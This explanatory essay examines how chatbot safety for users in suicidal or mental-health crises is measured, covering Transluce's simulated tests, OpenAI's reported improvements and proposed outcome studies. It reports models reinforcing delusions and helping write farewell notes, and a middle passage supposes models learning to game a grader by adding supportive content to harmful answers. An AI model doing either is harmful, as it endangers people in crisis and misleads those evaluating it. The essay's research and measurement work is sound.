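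The best outside evidence is a test of 77 AI model versions that the nonprofit Transluce published in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis, and automated judges scored them for 14 behaviours it had defined with clinicians. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and two other older models. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

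This supports OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but it does not test the 65 percent figure, which concerns a single update and real users. Transluce received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulations more realistic. It has done no paid evaluations, but 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

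Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce also found helpful and harmful content increasingly appearing in the same answer. A model may urge someone to seek support and still help write a farewell note. A grader could miss these mixed answers more often than plainly harmful ones. Suppose 10 percent of answers are harmful both before and after an update, but the grader catches 90 percent of the harmful answers before it and only 60 percent after it, when they come with a crisis line. The measured rate would fall by a third, from 9 to 6 percent, although the true rate had not changed. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train models and to track their performance, so its models could learn to satisfy the grader by adding supportive content to harmful answers.

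ChatGPT does much worse on other tests, partly because they count different things. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes a report by Slingshot, which sells a mental health chatbot called Ash. On subtle prompts about suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42 percent of the time, while Ash did so 6 percent of the time.

A related paper, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), puts the rate of "enabling or harmful content" about suicide and self-harm as high as 54.4 percent for general-purpose models. That figure is the average rate at which GPT-5 directly answered 30 questions about suicide, some of them harmless. GPT-5 always answered the lowest-risk questions directly and never directly answered the highest-risk ones. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the RAND researchers who wrote the questions had criticised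 Google's Gemini for refusing to say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. *Beyond Simulations* can therefore count a direct answer as harmful when the RAND researchers would consider it appropriate.

The newsletter Platformer welcomed OpenAI's figures in 2025 and hoped that within a year the company would show whether its changes had made the harms less common. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI's report on a later update, gives only results from internal tests, including that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This could mean that safe responses rose from 60 to 90 percent, which would reduce unsafe ones by 75 percent, or from 20 to 30 percent, which would reduce them by only 12.5 percent.

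### From a bad answer to an injury

An answer that does not fully comply might omit a crisis line or encourage someone to die. Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 such answers, of which 900 have minor faults and 100 are dangerous. An update that fixes 650 of the minor ones and none of the dangerous ones would reduce the total by 65 percent. OpenAI could show whether this had happened by reporting the reduction for each level of severity.

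Compliance is a surrogate outcome, like the physicians' ratings of notes at Penda, because an answer's compliance does not by itself determine whether the user is injured. If bad answers contribute to 5 percent of self-harm among these users, and all bad answers are equally dangerous, removing 65 percent of them would prevent about 3 percent of the self-harm. The benefit could be larger if good answers also persuade people to get help for a crisis that ChatGPT did not cause.

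OpenAI rarely learns what happens to a user after a conversation. Someone who stops writing may have called a friend, gone to sleep or died. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to protect users' privacy. Alerts to parents are one way to inform someone outside the conversation, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found they did not work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found other promised protections for teenagers were not working either.

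OpenAI still has good reasons to count bad answers. It can observe them directly, measure them within days of an update and test for them before release. It also controls what its model says, whereas suicide depends on many things it does not control, such as a person's illness, family and access to treatment. If a model gives a suicidal person dangerous advice, OpenAI should fix it without waiting for statistics on deaths. Researchers can also repeat simulated conversations with several models without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad answer.

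These are strong reasons to use the measure to improve ChatGPT, but a 65 percent reduction in bad answers is not an estimate of how many people the update protected.

### Studies that could follow users safely

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, where participants proposed that a trusted third party hold sensitive chat data for researchers. This third party could also link the data to health records. OpenAI would ask users in advance for permission, then send a label for each volunteer, such as "at risk, new model", under a code, without the conversation. Hospitals would send records of later emergency visits under the same code. The third party would match the two and publish only totals, so OpenAI would not see medical records and hospitals would not see chats.

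OpenAI could give an update to a random half of the volunteers a few weeks early. Researchers would use conversations from before the update to identify those at risk, since the new model could affect what people disclose, and then compare the two groups as assigned. Comparing volunteers by whether they got good or bad answers would not work, because people in deeper distress probably have conversations that are harder for the model to handle.

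Withholding a protection that clearly works would be wrong, but a trial could test some choices that experts are unsure about. For instance, firmly pushing a user towards a crisis line may get them help, or it may end the only conversation they were willing to have. The trial could compare this with continuing the conversation while still offering the crisis line.

If 2 percent of at-risk volunteers went to hospital for self-harm during the follow-up period, the trial would need about 146,000 people to detect a fall to 1.8 percent. That is more than Penda could recruit, but about an eighth of the 1.2 million people whom OpenAI estimated to be at risk in a single week. But people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, so the result might not apply to everyone.

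In a smaller study, hospitals could ask patients who had harmed themselves to donate recent chats, as Brooks did, and ask the same of similar patients in distress who had not harmed themselves. Clinicians would rate the chatbot's answers without knowing which group each patient was in. This would be quicker than a trial, but patients who were already worse off might still have had both more bad answers and more injuries.

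Any of these studies would also need a reliable way to classify conversations. Stamatis and colleagues show how to check one on real chats. With users' consent and approval from an ethics board, they ran a language model over 20,000 conversations with Ash, and psychologists reviewed those in which the model suspected a risk that Ash's own detector had missed. Every case of suicide risk the psychologists found included crisis resources, but three cases of self-harm without suicidal intent did not. The psychologists did not review conversations that neither system had flagged, so they could have missed other cases.

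Reviewing a random sample of unflagged ChatGPT users would be a slow way to find missed cases, because with the 90 percent sensitive detector above, 10,000 of these users would include only one or two. Reviewers could find more by oversampling conversations that the detector almost flagged, and then weight the results to represent all users.
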